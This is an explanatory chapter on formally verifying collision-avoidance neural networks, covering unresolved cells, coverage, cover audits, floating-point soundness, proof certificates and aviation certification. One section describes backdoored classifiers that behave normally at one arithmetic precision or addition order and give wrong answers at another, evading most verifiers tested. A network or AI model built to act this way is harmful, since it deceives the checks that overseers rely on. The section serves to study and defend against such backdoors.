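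Closed-loop tools have their own yearly competition, separate from the one in which Ladner and colleagues report results for single decisions by the ACAS Xu networks. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) applied five tools to 12 benchmarks, including VerticalCAS with a level intruder, the same kind of encounter that Julian and Kochenderfer analysed in 2019. One tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the other four hold each command until the next decision. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools, also to 12 benchmarks.

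## Dealing with cells that stay unresolved

A verifier rarely resolves every cell on the first run, whether it is checking single decisions or whole encounters. How to handle the remaining cells depends on why they are unresolved, so an engineer should find out the reason before using more computing time on them.

### Why a cell stays open

A cell can stay unresolved because the property is false somewhere inside it, because the bounds are too loose, because the solver ran out of time, or because a decision surface passes through it. The margin, the amount by which an input satisfies the property, helps tell these causes apart. For a property that requires a particular advisory, the margin is the gap between that advisory's score and the best score among the other advisories. The lowest margin in a cell lies between the verifier's lower bound and the lowest margin found by running the network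 at sample points.

Suppose the true lowest margin in a cell is 40 and the verifier's first bound is −300, which is 340 too low. If this error halves whenever the sides of the cell halve, the next bounds are −130, −45, −2.5 and 18.75, so the whole cell passes in the fourth round. Every sample point has a margin of at least 40. A rising bound combined with sample margins well above zero therefore suggests loose bounds. At a decision surface the margin itself falls to zero, so tighter bounds cannot make a cell that contains one pass.

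| Cause | Effect of further halving | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Property false over a region | some parts violate it everywhere, and the parts along the region's edge stay open | run the network at sample points, then try to prove the opposite property |
| Loose bounds | every part passes at some depth | use tighter bounds or an exact solver on the same cell |
| Time limit | the parts finish, often well within the limit | allow more time on the same cell |
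| Decision surface | parts on either side settle, while the open volume roughly halves each round and never reaches zero | compare the advisories at the corners |

A violation in a very small region looks like loose bounds until a sample lands in it or a complete solver finds it.

### When two advisories tie

Suppose that weak left and strong left have equal scores along a surface inside a cell, and that the network's advisory is weak left on one side of the surface and strong left on the other. A property that requires weak left throughout the cell is then false, and so is one that requires strong left throughout. No verifier can prove either property.

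Splitting a cell that contains a tie between two advisories only confines the tie to a smaller cell. For example, if the advisories' scores differ by x − 1/3, where x is a single input between 0 and 1, they tie at x = 1/3. Repeated halving shrinks the cell containing the tie from 0–1 to 0–1/2, then to 1/4–1/2 and 1/4–3/8, but never eliminates it. Even a cut at exactly 1/3 would leave the tie on the edge of both new cells.

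A property that allows either advisory fails only if a third one scores at least as well as both. If the lowest score wins, a violation by advisory $c$ satisfies

$$y_c \le y_{\text{weak left}} \quad\text{and}\quad y_c \le y_{\text{strong left}}.$$

With five advisories, this takes three queries, one for each possible $c$. Where two advisories tie, the third-best score is usually worse by some margin, so a small enough cell passes. Where three advisories meet, the property has to allow all three. Such a property is useful only if every advisory it allows is acceptable in that cell.

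### Twelve days on 198,764 starting cells

Clavière and colleagues' closed-loop analysis of the ACAS Xu networks left many cells unresolved. In their 198,764 starting cells, the intruder is on a circle 8,000 ft from the ownship and flies in a straight line at 600 ft/s, while the ownship flies at 700 ft/s.

The program follows each cell forward as a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in. It encloses the motion in ten steps per second, so it also covers the time between decisions. At each decision, ReluVal lists the advisories the network could give anywhere in the box, and the program continues with a separate copy of the box for each one. With five advisories and 20 decisions there could be 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion, so the program keeps at most five. When there are more, it merges the two closest boxes with the same advisory into the smallest box that contains both.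 This limits the running time, but the new box includes states the aircraft cannot reach.

A starting cell passes if no box touches the 500 ft collision disc and all the boxes leave the 8,000 ft circle within 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues split each failing cell into eight by halving it in all three dimensions, and repeated this at most once. After 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting cells safe. The figure was about 75% for intruders coming from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% for those coming from other directions. The difficult regions took at least 50 times as long to analyse.

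The 20-second limit may explain part of the shortfall. If neither aircraft turned, an intruder that entered the circle 50 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose, on a heading 45 degrees to the left of the ownship's, would pass about 970 ft away and take 31 seconds to leave the circle. Its cell would fail the test without any collision. The ownship would probably turn, which could make the time longer or shorter, but rerunning these cells with a longer limit would be an easy first check.

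### What 90.3% measures

If $K_0$ is the number of starting cells and $n_d$ is the number of cells that pass after $d$ rounds of splitting, the coverage in percent is

$$c = \frac{100}{K_0}\left(n_0 + \frac{n_1}{8} + \frac{n_2}{64}\right).$$

For example, take four starting cells, two of which pass immediately. The third splits into eight parts, of which six pass. The other two parts split into 16, of which nine pass. The fourth starting cell splits into eight and then 64 parts, none of which pass. The coverage is then

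$$\frac{100}{4}\left(2 + \frac{6}{8} + \frac{9}{64}\right) = 72.3\%.$$

The remaining 27.7% consists of 71 cells of the smallest size. In the real analysis, the unproved 9.7% corresponds to about 1.2 million such cells.

The coverage would be a probability only if every starting cell were equally likely in flight, and nothing suggests that they are. The starting set includes intruders directly behind the ownship. At 600 ft/s they cannot catch an ownship flying at 700 ft/s, so they drop out of range at once and their cells are easy to verify. By a rough calculation from the two speeds, the intruder drops out of range this way in about 30% of the starting states. The formula also gives equal weight to all eight parts of a split cell, although the circle of starting positions may pass through only some of them.

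A coverage figure should not be read as a score for the controller, because the unproved 9.7% may include many safe cells. If the ownship ignored its advisories and flew straight, the intruder would move past it in a straight line and come within 500 ft of it for only about 3% of the starting states. Doing nothing would therefore be safe for about 97% of them, more than the 90.3% proved for the networks. This doesn't mean that the networks are worse than doing nothing, since the 90.3% leaves out any safe cells that weren't proved.

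### Splitting again, or looking for a violation

Splitting the 1.2 million unresolved cells again along all three variables would produce 9.9 million cells. Clavière and colleagues suggest splitting only along the variable that most influences the system, which would produce about 2.5 million.

Smaller cells can sometimes make an inconclusive analysis conclusive. Irfan and colleagues first analysed ACAS sXu at one pair of speeds with 6.86 million cells and got an inconclusive result. They then used smaller cells for the intruder's position, 34.6 million in total, and proved that no collision was reachable. The average ReluVal run for one network rose only from about three hours to four. But when they let the turn rates vary by 0.2 degrees per second, they could guarantee a separation of only 475 ft even with the finer grid, just short of the required 500 ft. They note that over-approximation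 may be the cause, so the system could still be safe.

Splitting is a poor way to deal with boundary cells. With $n$ inputs, reducing their total volume by a factor of $r$ takes about $r^{n-1}$ times as many cells. A tenfold reduction therefore takes about 100 times as many cells with three inputs and 10,000 times as many with five.

If loose bounds don't seem to be the cause, the engineer next looks for a real violation. To check a single decision, the engineer runs the network at the corners of the cell, at random points, and at the input where the verifier's bound is worst. To check a closed-loop property, the engineer simulates encounters that start inside the cell. Clavière and colleagues propose adding a falsification method, which actively searches for trajectories that end in a collision. If the search finds no violation, the cell stays unresolved. If it finds one, the engineer can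 try to prove the opposite property on parts of the cell to find out how far the fault extends, or use Mosaic, which Teuber and colleagues used to list all the unsafe regions of their networks.

### Changing the property or the network

A property may be stricter than the system needs, especially near a decision boundary. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, compared networks with the ACAS Xu lookup table on boxes whose corners are neighbouring table points. A network passes on a box if every advisory it can give there is one that the table gives at some corner:

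$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(\text{box}) \;\subseteq\; \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(\text{box}).$$

If the corners of a box have different advisories, the network may use any of them and may switch between them anywhere in the box. The rule is still strict, because in 87% of the boxes the table has a single advisory, and the network must match it throughout the box. A network that switches advisories one box too early or too late will fail in such a box.

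The remaining option is to change the network. Clavière and colleagues suggest producing new training data for the regions with many unresolved cells. But retraining can change every weight, so the old proofs no longer apply, even for cells that passed easily. A large unresolved region can also simply result from a mistake made when generating the network. Sydney Katz and colleagues report that their analysis exposed an error in the bounds used to generate their networks, which they might otherwise have missed.

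How a network is trained can also affect how easy it is to verify. *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023) gives later results for the comparison with the table. The smaller test has fixed speeds and 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. In the larger test, both speeds also vary, giving about 36.8 million five-dimensional boxes.

| Label | Fixed speeds: time | Boxes proved | Varying speeds: time | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
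| Reluplex NN | 5 days | 84% | over a year | – |
| adversarial | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Corner | 32 hours | 90% | over a month | – |
| deellip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The labels seem to refer to different networks or ways of training them. "Reluplex NN" is probably the public set, and deel-lip is a library for training networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate. If this reading is right, training with verification in mind made the smaller test about 280 times as fast and raised the share of boxes proved. But at least 6% of the boxes remained unproved for every network.

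### Carrying every possible advisory forward

A closed-loop analysis can leave boundary cells unresolved and follow every advisory the network might give there, as Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis does. When Sydney Katz and colleagues compute collision probabilities, they assume the worst of these advisories and also have to allow for the different cells the aircraft could reach next.

Suppose that advisory $a$ has several possible outcomes, with probabilities $p_i$, and that outcome $i$ takes the aircraft from cell $c$ to somewhere in a set of cells $C_{a,i}$. The upper bound on the probability of a collision from $c$ is then

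$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_{a,i}} P(c'),$$

where $A_c$ is the list of possible advisories. For example, let three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst cells they can lead to under "climb" have bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, the total for that advisory is 0.033. If the bounds under "do not climb" are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.30, the total is 0.086. The cell gets the higher value, 0.086, even if the network advises "do not climb" only in one small corner.

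The bound can be too high because most points in the cell may not get the worst advisory, or may not lead to the worst next cell. Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell when the bounds of the possible next cells for one outcome differed by more than a threshold, or when the totals for the cell's possible advisories did. They tested this on VerticalCAS with the intruder descending at 90 ft/s. The last column below is the highest collision probability among all cells 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

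| Cells split further | Number of cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after the first splitting along decision boundaries | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Next cells or advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from following the motion more precisely. Further work on the decision boundaries took four times as long and reduced the bound only from 3.05% to 2.68%, perhaps because the first round of splitting had already dealt with them well enough. In a closed-loop analysis, it therefore makes sense to check whether the boundary cells affect the final result before trying to shrink them.

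For the full problem, in which the intruder's vertical rate also varies, the bound was 6.05% after about ten days on nine processor cores. This figure applies to the worst starting cell, where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 ft below the ownship. It also depends on a deliberately pessimistic model in which the pilot follows the previous advisory instead of the current one and, after most advisories, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. It is therefore not an estimate of how often real aircraft would collide.

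### Bounding the probability of the remainder

For a single decision, the engineer can leave some cells unresolved and calculate how likely an input is to fall in one of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for inputs that follow a normal distribution. They sort boxes into those where the property always holds, those where it always fails, and those still unknown. The probability that the property holds then lies between

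$$L = \sum_{\text{safe boxes}} P(\text{box}) \quad\text{and}\quad U = 1 - \sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}} P(\text{box}).$$

If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. At each step, the program works on the unknown box with the highest probability. It samples points there, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to violating the property, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree is a sequence of cuts parallel to the axes that tend to follow the edge of the unsafe region.

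Li and colleagues tested property φ₂ on nine ACAS Xu networks. Their paper describes φ₂ as forbidding the network from choosing "clear of conflict", whereas the original property forbids "clear of conflict" from having the worst score. The probability that the property holds is between 98.47% and 100% for one network and between 92.36% and 99.99% for another. The analysis took between 47 and 386 seconds per network on a graphics processor. With a rule of always halving the longest side, it did not finish for any of the nine within two hours.

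In theory, the program can continue until the total unknown probability is as small as the engineer likes. In the tests, it stopped earlier, when no single unknown box had a probability above 10⁻⁵. In the second of those two networks, the unknown boxes had a total probability of 7.6%, so there were at least 7,600 of them. Discarding them is sound only because their probability is still counted in the gap between L and U.

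This kind of result is useful when an input has a known error distribution, such as sensor noise around one measured state. A normal distribution is much harder to justify for all the encounters an aircraft might have. The bound also covers only one decision, and the risks add up over an encounter. If the remainder has a 1% probability at each decision, the chance of entering it at least once in 40 decisions could be as high as 40%.

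Clavière and colleagues cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour as an example of an aviation requirement. Even if we treat this as a limit per decision, shrinking an unresolved remainder of 1% along a decision surface to 10⁻⁹ would take about 10²⁸ times as many cells with five inputs, assuming probability is proportional to volume. Splitting alone cannot achieve this, so the system needs a safe fallback for inputs that fall in unresolved cells.

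### Handing unresolved cells to the lookup table

Damour and colleagues solve this problem by keeping part of the original table. Before each decision, their system checks whether the current state lies in a box where the network failed the comparison. If so, it uses the table; otherwise, it runs the network. The combined controller therefore always gives an advisory that the table gives at one of the corners of the current box. This works whether the network was wrong in a failed box or the verifier could not finish checking it.

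The smaller test, with 304,000 boxes, covered aircraft at the same altitude, with the ownship at 438 ft/s and the intruder at 414 ft/s. DeepPoly, a fast bounding tool, processed the boxes in about 15 minutes. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network, on the boxes that DeepPoly had left unresolved. Most of these were in regions where the table's advisory is a turn.

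Storing the lower and upper corners of a failed box takes 24 bytes. For networks of the public design, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kB, which implies about 40,600 boxes. For two newly trained sets, it took up only about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. The smaller figure may not be typical, since between 18,000 and 49,000 boxes remained unproved in Pagetti's later results for the same total number of boxes.

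The list of unproved boxes grows quickly once the speeds vary. With 93.4% of the 36.8 million boxes proved, about 2.4 million are left over. Storing their corners would take 97 MB before adding any table entries, close to the 120 MB limit that motivated the networks. Using one bit for every box to mark whether it failed would take 4.6 MB, but the system would still need table entries for the failed boxes.

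Damour and colleagues avoided this by arguing that their two fixed speeds are usually the worst case. This is an unproven assumption about the table, and many of the collisions Bak and Tran found in the public networks involved a much slower ownship and a much faster intruder.

Clavière and colleagues suggest a different handover, in which the system switches to a more robust controller if an encounter starts in an unproved cell. The system only has to check once per encounter, because a proof for a starting cell covers the whole encounter until the intruder leaves. But someone still has to show that the backup controller is safe when an encounter starts in one of the unproved cells.

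### What to record about unresolved cells

Until someone resolves them, unresolved cells belong with the failures in any safety argument. A coverage figure alone isn't enough for another engineer to continue the work or judge the risk. The record should include:

- the exact limits of every unresolved cell, and the network it belongs to
- the verifier and its settings, including the smallest cell size, the time limit and, for a closed-loop property, the length of encounter covered
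- how the last attempt on each cell ended, with the verifier's bound and the lowest margin found by sampling
- the input that produced each known violation, so that anyone can run it again
- the number and total volume of open cells after each round of splitting, which help to show whether they lie along a surface
- how any percentage weights the cells, and the assumed distribution of inputs behind any probability
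- what the aircraft will do when its state falls in one of these cells, and the evidence that this is safe

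## Checking the cover and stating what it certifies

Once every cell has a proof or a fallback, a reviewer, often a certification engineer who did not build the cover, must decide whether to accept the result. The overall claim can be false even if every proof in the log is correct, because a cell may be missing or the program on the aircraft may compute something slightly different from what was verified.

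### Gaps that a volume check misses

An obvious check is to add up the volumes of the cells and compare the total with the volume of the domain. Suppose the domain is a square with sides of length 1, cut into quarters, and the log contains these four rows:

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 |
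| 4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 |

The log has the expected four rows, and their areas add up to 1. But rows 3 and 4 describe the same cell, and no row covers the upper right quarter. This can happen if a crashed job restarts in the wrong place.

You can check a small cover reliably by collecting all the limits in each input, here 0, 0.5 and 1, and drawing the grid they define. No cell has an edge inside a box of this grid, so testing one interior point shows whether the whole box is covered. The point (0.75, 0.75) is in none of the four rows, which reveals the gap. With 200 intervals in each of five inputs, though, the grid has 320 billion boxes to test.

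A large cover is easier to check if the cuts that produced it are saved. The auditor's program checks that the starting box contains the domain, then follows the cuts. It checks that the two parts at each cut meet at the same stored number and that every final part has a result. A cover of N cells cut from one box has N − 1 cuts, so this takes little longer than reading the log. For a closed-loop proof, the auditor does the same for the starting states or, if the search runs backwards, for the set of collisions.

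A volume check also needs a tolerance for rounding, and that tolerance can hide thin gaps. A cover that takes π as 3.141592, as Katz and colleagues did in their properties, leaves out about one part in five million of an angle's range. A check with a tolerance of one part in a million would miss this gap. Angles in the gap can occur when the intruder is exactly behind the ownship, because the usual arctangent function can then return the computer's value for π, about 3.14159265. In 32-bit arithmetic the stored value is about 3.14159274, so even a cover that ends at the 64-bit value leaves it out. Extending the outer cells to ±3.1416 closes both gaps.

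Rounding can open gaps at other edges too. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding ten copies of 0.1 one at a time gives 0.9999999999999999. If a program builds a cover of 0 to 1 this way, the cover leaves out 1, and the network receives exactly 1 whenever the flight code reduces a larger input to 1. Neighbouring cells should share one stored number for their common face.

If a cover leaves out only the face between two proved cells, the proof may still be valid. ReLU networks are continuous, so if one score is at least as high as another on both sides of a face, the same is true on the face. This argument does not work for strict inequalities. For example, |x − 0.5| > 0 holds everywhere except at x = 0.5.

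### Discrete cases and rescaled inputs

ACAS Xu needs a complete cover for each of its 45 networks. The auditor should count the cells for each network separately, because the grand total can be correct even if one network was checked twice and another was never checked. Comparing the checksum of each network file with that of the file on the aircraft also catches mislabeled files. If the engineer has left out a case, as when Irfan and colleagues replaced five networks with a constant advisory, the reason should be recorded in the log.

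A cell whose lower limit is above its upper limit contains no points, so every property holds on it. A verifier may well report such a cell as proved, but it is easy to detect by comparing the limits.

The cells must also contain the physical region after the inputs have been rescaled. For the public ACAS Xu networks, the distance becomes

$$x_0 = \frac{\rho - 19{,}791.091}{60{,}261}.$$

The region of property φ₃ starts at 1,500 ft, or −0.3035312 in the network's units. Rounding this to −0.30353 moves the start of the box to about 1,500.07 ft, which leaves out nearly an inch. Between neighbouring cells, such rounding only moves their shared face, but at the outer edge it cuts off part of the region, so lower limits there should be rounded down and upper limits up.

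The flight code makes its own rounding errors when it rescales an input. For these networks in 32-bit arithmetic, these errors should be around 10⁻⁷ in the network's units. Widening every cell by 10⁻⁶ on each side would therefore be more than enough, and would add only 0.06 ft to each end of the distance range.

### Running the log again

To repeat a result, another engineer needs the network's checksum, the verifier's version and settings, and the exact limits of every cell. A 64-bit floating-point number printed with fewer than 17 significant digits may not read back as the same value, so the log should use at least 17.

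Rerunning a random sample is a good first test. If 0.1% of the results are wrong, a sample of 3,000 cells has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But 0.1% of the 74.1 million HorizontalCAS cells is 74,100 cells, so a sample with no errors can't replace a proof. Rerunning every query is often practical. The HorizontalCAS queries took 227 CPU-hours, or about three and a half hours on 64 processors. Using a different verifier for the second run makes it less likely that both runs contain the same mistake.

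### Real-number proofs and floating-point programs

Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds after almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this rounding can make a proof wrong in practice. For an ordinary trained network and a complete verifier, they developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict the verifier's claims. They also designed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

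Some verifiers allow for their own rounding errors and so correctly bound the exact output. Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that even these bounds may not contain the output of the deployed program. They demonstrated this with the networks mentioned earlier that behave differently once deployed, which are classifiers of handwritten digits with a planted backdoor. One version uses a unit that computes

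$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}.$$

Evaluated from left to right, this gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Further units use the result to switch the network between normal behavior and wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

Three other backdoors respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. With one of them, a graphics processor running PyTorch classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it received them one at a time, and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

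Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including three of β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-based backdoors but missed the hardest one and the backdoor that responds to precision. The hardest order-based backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, but some order of addition could still activate it.

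These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a unit that subtracts two numbers in the millions to leave 1. The 2020 result is more relevant to an ordinary controller because it involved a network that nobody had tampered with. The danger in that case comes from inputs where the property holds by a tiny margin.

An engineer can deal with small margins by bounding the rounding error. Suppose a unit adds $n$ products $w_j z_j$ and a constant $b$. Whatever order the computer uses, a standard result puts the error at no more than about

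$$(n+1)\,u\,\Big(\sum_j |w_j z_j| + |b|\Big),$$

where $u$ is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. With 50 inputs to a unit, the factor in front of the bracket is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The engineer also has to carry forward errors from earlier layers, multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. If every final score is within ε of its exact value throughout a cell, then an advisory that leads by more than 2ε in the real-number proof also wins on the aircraft. Cells with a smaller lead go back on the unresolved list. For the backdoor unit above, the bound is about 6, far more than the difference of 1 on which the backdoor depends, so this method would not approve it.

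The bound is conservative because it covers every order of addition. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order exactly is NP-hard. If the flight computer always uses the same order, a verifier can follow that order and get tighter bounds that are still sound. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, since its rounding errors have known limits. If the controller's inputs are rounded to a grid, running the flight program at every grid point avoids the problem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of the continuing research on proofs for floating-point programs.

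### Proofs that a simpler program can check

The verifier's arithmetic and code can also contain errors. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), mature verifiers are so complex that verifying them is close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof, called a certificate, that a much simpler program can check.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) sets out a method of this kind, which its developers added to Marabou. The certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem, with a contradiction at the end of every branch. The network used earlier to compare bounding methods,

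$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad -1 \le s \le 1,$$

gives a small example. To prove that $y$ is at most 1.5, the verifier assumes that $y > 1.5$ and splits on the second unit.

- If the unit is active, then $y = (s+1) - s = 1$, so the assumption becomes 1 > 1.5.
- If the unit is inactive, then $s \le 0$ and the assumption becomes $s + 1 > 1.5$. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1.5 again.

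The certificate records the split and the multiplier for each inequality in the sum. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them can take a long search.

The checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query. It then visits every branch, checks that any intermediate results follow from permitted rules, and adds up the inequalities at the end. If a rounding error led the verifier to a false result, the sum will not give a contradiction and the user gets a warning. If the result is right and only part of the proof is faulty, the user can take a proof of that part from another solver.

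The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This let them prove facts about the checker, including the Farkas lemma it relies on.

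Certificates are most useful for the few cells that need a long search. Where simple interval bounds are enough, the auditor can recompute the bounds in a fraction of a millisecond. A certificate applies to the network as computed in real arithmetic, so the auditor still has to allow for rounding on the aircraft. Since each certificate covers one query, the auditor must also check that the queries match the cells and that the cells cover the domain.

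Independent checking may also spare an engineer some regulatory work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) usually expects formal approval, called qualification, for a tool whose output nobody checks. EASA (2026) suggested in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. The same reasoning would apply to a neural network verifier, although it is not itself an AI-based tool.

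### Writing out the certified sentence

A finished cover for single decisions supports a statement of the form

$$\forall a \in A \;\; \forall \tau \in T \;\; \forall x \in D : \quad \mathrm{advice}(a, \tau, x) \in \mathrm{Allowed}(a, \tau, x).$$

In words, for every previous advisory $a$, every time $\tau$ until loss of separation, and every input $x$ in the domain, the controller gives an advisory that the property allows. This advisory is the output of the whole flight program, including any rescaling, rounding and tie-breaking rules.

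A closed-loop statement has more to specify:

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall m \in M \;\; \forall t \in [0, T] : \quad \text{the state at time } t \text{ is not a collision}.$$

The set $S_0$ contains the starting states. Each $m$ in $M$ is one permitted combination of intruder movements, pilot responses and sensor errors. The strength of the statement depends heavily on $M$. In many published proofs, $M$ allows only an intruder that flies straight, a pilot who responds perfectly and sensors that make no errors.

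For the original HorizontalCAS networks, the certified sentence would be: "If the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and follows every advisory at the exact turn rate, and a single intruder flies straight at 185 ft/s, then with perfect measurements the aircraft are not within 500 ft of each other at any one-second check after they lose vertical separation." Nobody has proved the broader claim that HorizontalCAS prevents collisions.

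It is easy to claim more than a proof establishes. For example, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be exactly the same as the lookup table's. But their property accepts any advisory found at a corner of the box, so the network may differ from the table where the corners disagree.

The statement of what the cover certifies must also include any condition in the property. For example, the VerticalCAS property of Julian and colleagues applies only when at least one advisory can still avoid a collision. The property holds automatically wherever the condition is false, so an auditor should ask how much of the domain satisfies the condition.

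The next table lists what the HorizontalCAS sentence leaves as assumptions, with the kind of evidence that could support each one.

| Subject | Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | measurements are exact | tested error limits, and cells enlarged to include them |
| Ownship | it turns immediately and at exact rates | flight tests, and a proof over a range of responses |
| Intruder | there is only one, flying straight at a fixed speed | traffic records, and a proof over a range of movements |
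| Inputs outside the domain | they never occur | a range check on board, with a safe fallback |
| Flight program | it gives the advisories that the verifier found | rounding margins, checksums and tests on the flight computer |
| Property | 500 ft of separation is what safety requires | expert review, simulation and experience in service |

Some of these assumptions have already affected results. For example, sensor errors invalidated the HorizontalCAS proof. The choice of property also matters, since Bak and Tran found collisions with the public ACAS Xu networks despite earlier open-loop proofs.

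### How the ACAS Xu case was argued

Aviation authorities normally approve software by checking that engineers have written down every requirement, traced it to the code, and tested the code thoroughly. None of this works well for a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a standard measure of testing is the share of the code the tests exercise. A single test exercises every neuron to some degree, so it can score 100% while revealing almost nothing about the network.

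Damour and colleagues instead organised their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Their case has about 120 elements, including claims, evidence, the reasoning that connects them, the grounds for trusting that reasoning, and "defeaters", which describe circumstances in which a conclusion might be false.

The argument starts from the lookup table, which the authorities had already accepted as part of the ACAS Xu standard. One claim is that the engineers have identified and dealt with every situation in which the networks are not robust. The evidence is that each box is checked against the table, and the system uses the table wherever a box fails. One defeater, or possible objection, is that agreement with standardised data may not be enough. The response relies on simulations that compare complete encounters flown with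 the networks and with the table. Damour and colleagues argue that the ten properties of Katz and colleagues could not support certification, because there are too few of them and they are not explicitly linked to the ACAS Xu standard.

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned this kind of argument into reusable patterns for the objectives of a planned industry standard for machine learning, and applied the patterns to ACAS Xu. The standard was still a draft, and they warned that parts of the argument might have to change. Their paper is therefore a proposal for how to make the argument, and no authority has approved the networks based on it.

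### Where the standards stand in late 2026

That standard has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, because the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing it together. Their joint committee dates from 2019. The draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, and at that time SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target publication date of 31 December.

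| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning | draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information and use cases for ED-324 | help with applying the standard | drafts, due 30 June 2027 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | proposed specifications for trustworthy AI | comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September |
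| EASA's second proposal | rules for particular areas of aviation | planned |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | guidance extended to reinforcement learning and advanced automation | comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The status of both proposals is from Ryan (2026), *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and the deadline for the concept paper is from EASA's announcement.

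ED-324 may not apply to a system like ACAS Xu, even once it is published. Aviation standards grade equipment from level A, for the most dangerous failures, to level D, for minor ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the first edition would cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA likewise intends at first to accept machine learning only below level B, and only when the training is supervised and done before the system enters service. The ACAS Xu networks meet the training condition, since they learned from a fixed table, but an automatic system that prevents mid-air collisions could well need level A or B.

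Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argued for an exception that would allow networks up to level A if they have a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. The developer would have to show the absence of unintended behaviour, for example by formal methods or extremely dense testing. A complete cover is this kind of evidence. It would also help meet an EASA objective to set measurable limits on how a network behaves on inputs it did not see in training.

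The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far worked from individual applications. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished product. A cover suits the FAA's view because it is evidence about the finished network, however it was trained. But the FAA defines a model's behaviour to include its outputs for inputs outside the operating domain, so an applicant would need the range check as well as the cover.

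### The dispute over advanced AI

Researchers disagree about whether proofs of this kind could make much more capable AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett and others, argues that they could. It proposes that developers of high-stakes AI provide a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The HorizontalCAS analysis already has this form, with equations of motion as its world model and 500 ft of separation as its specification.

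Their main argument is that tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, which is also why researchers moved from simulation to covers. They would accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. They expect AI to help build the world models and find the proofs.

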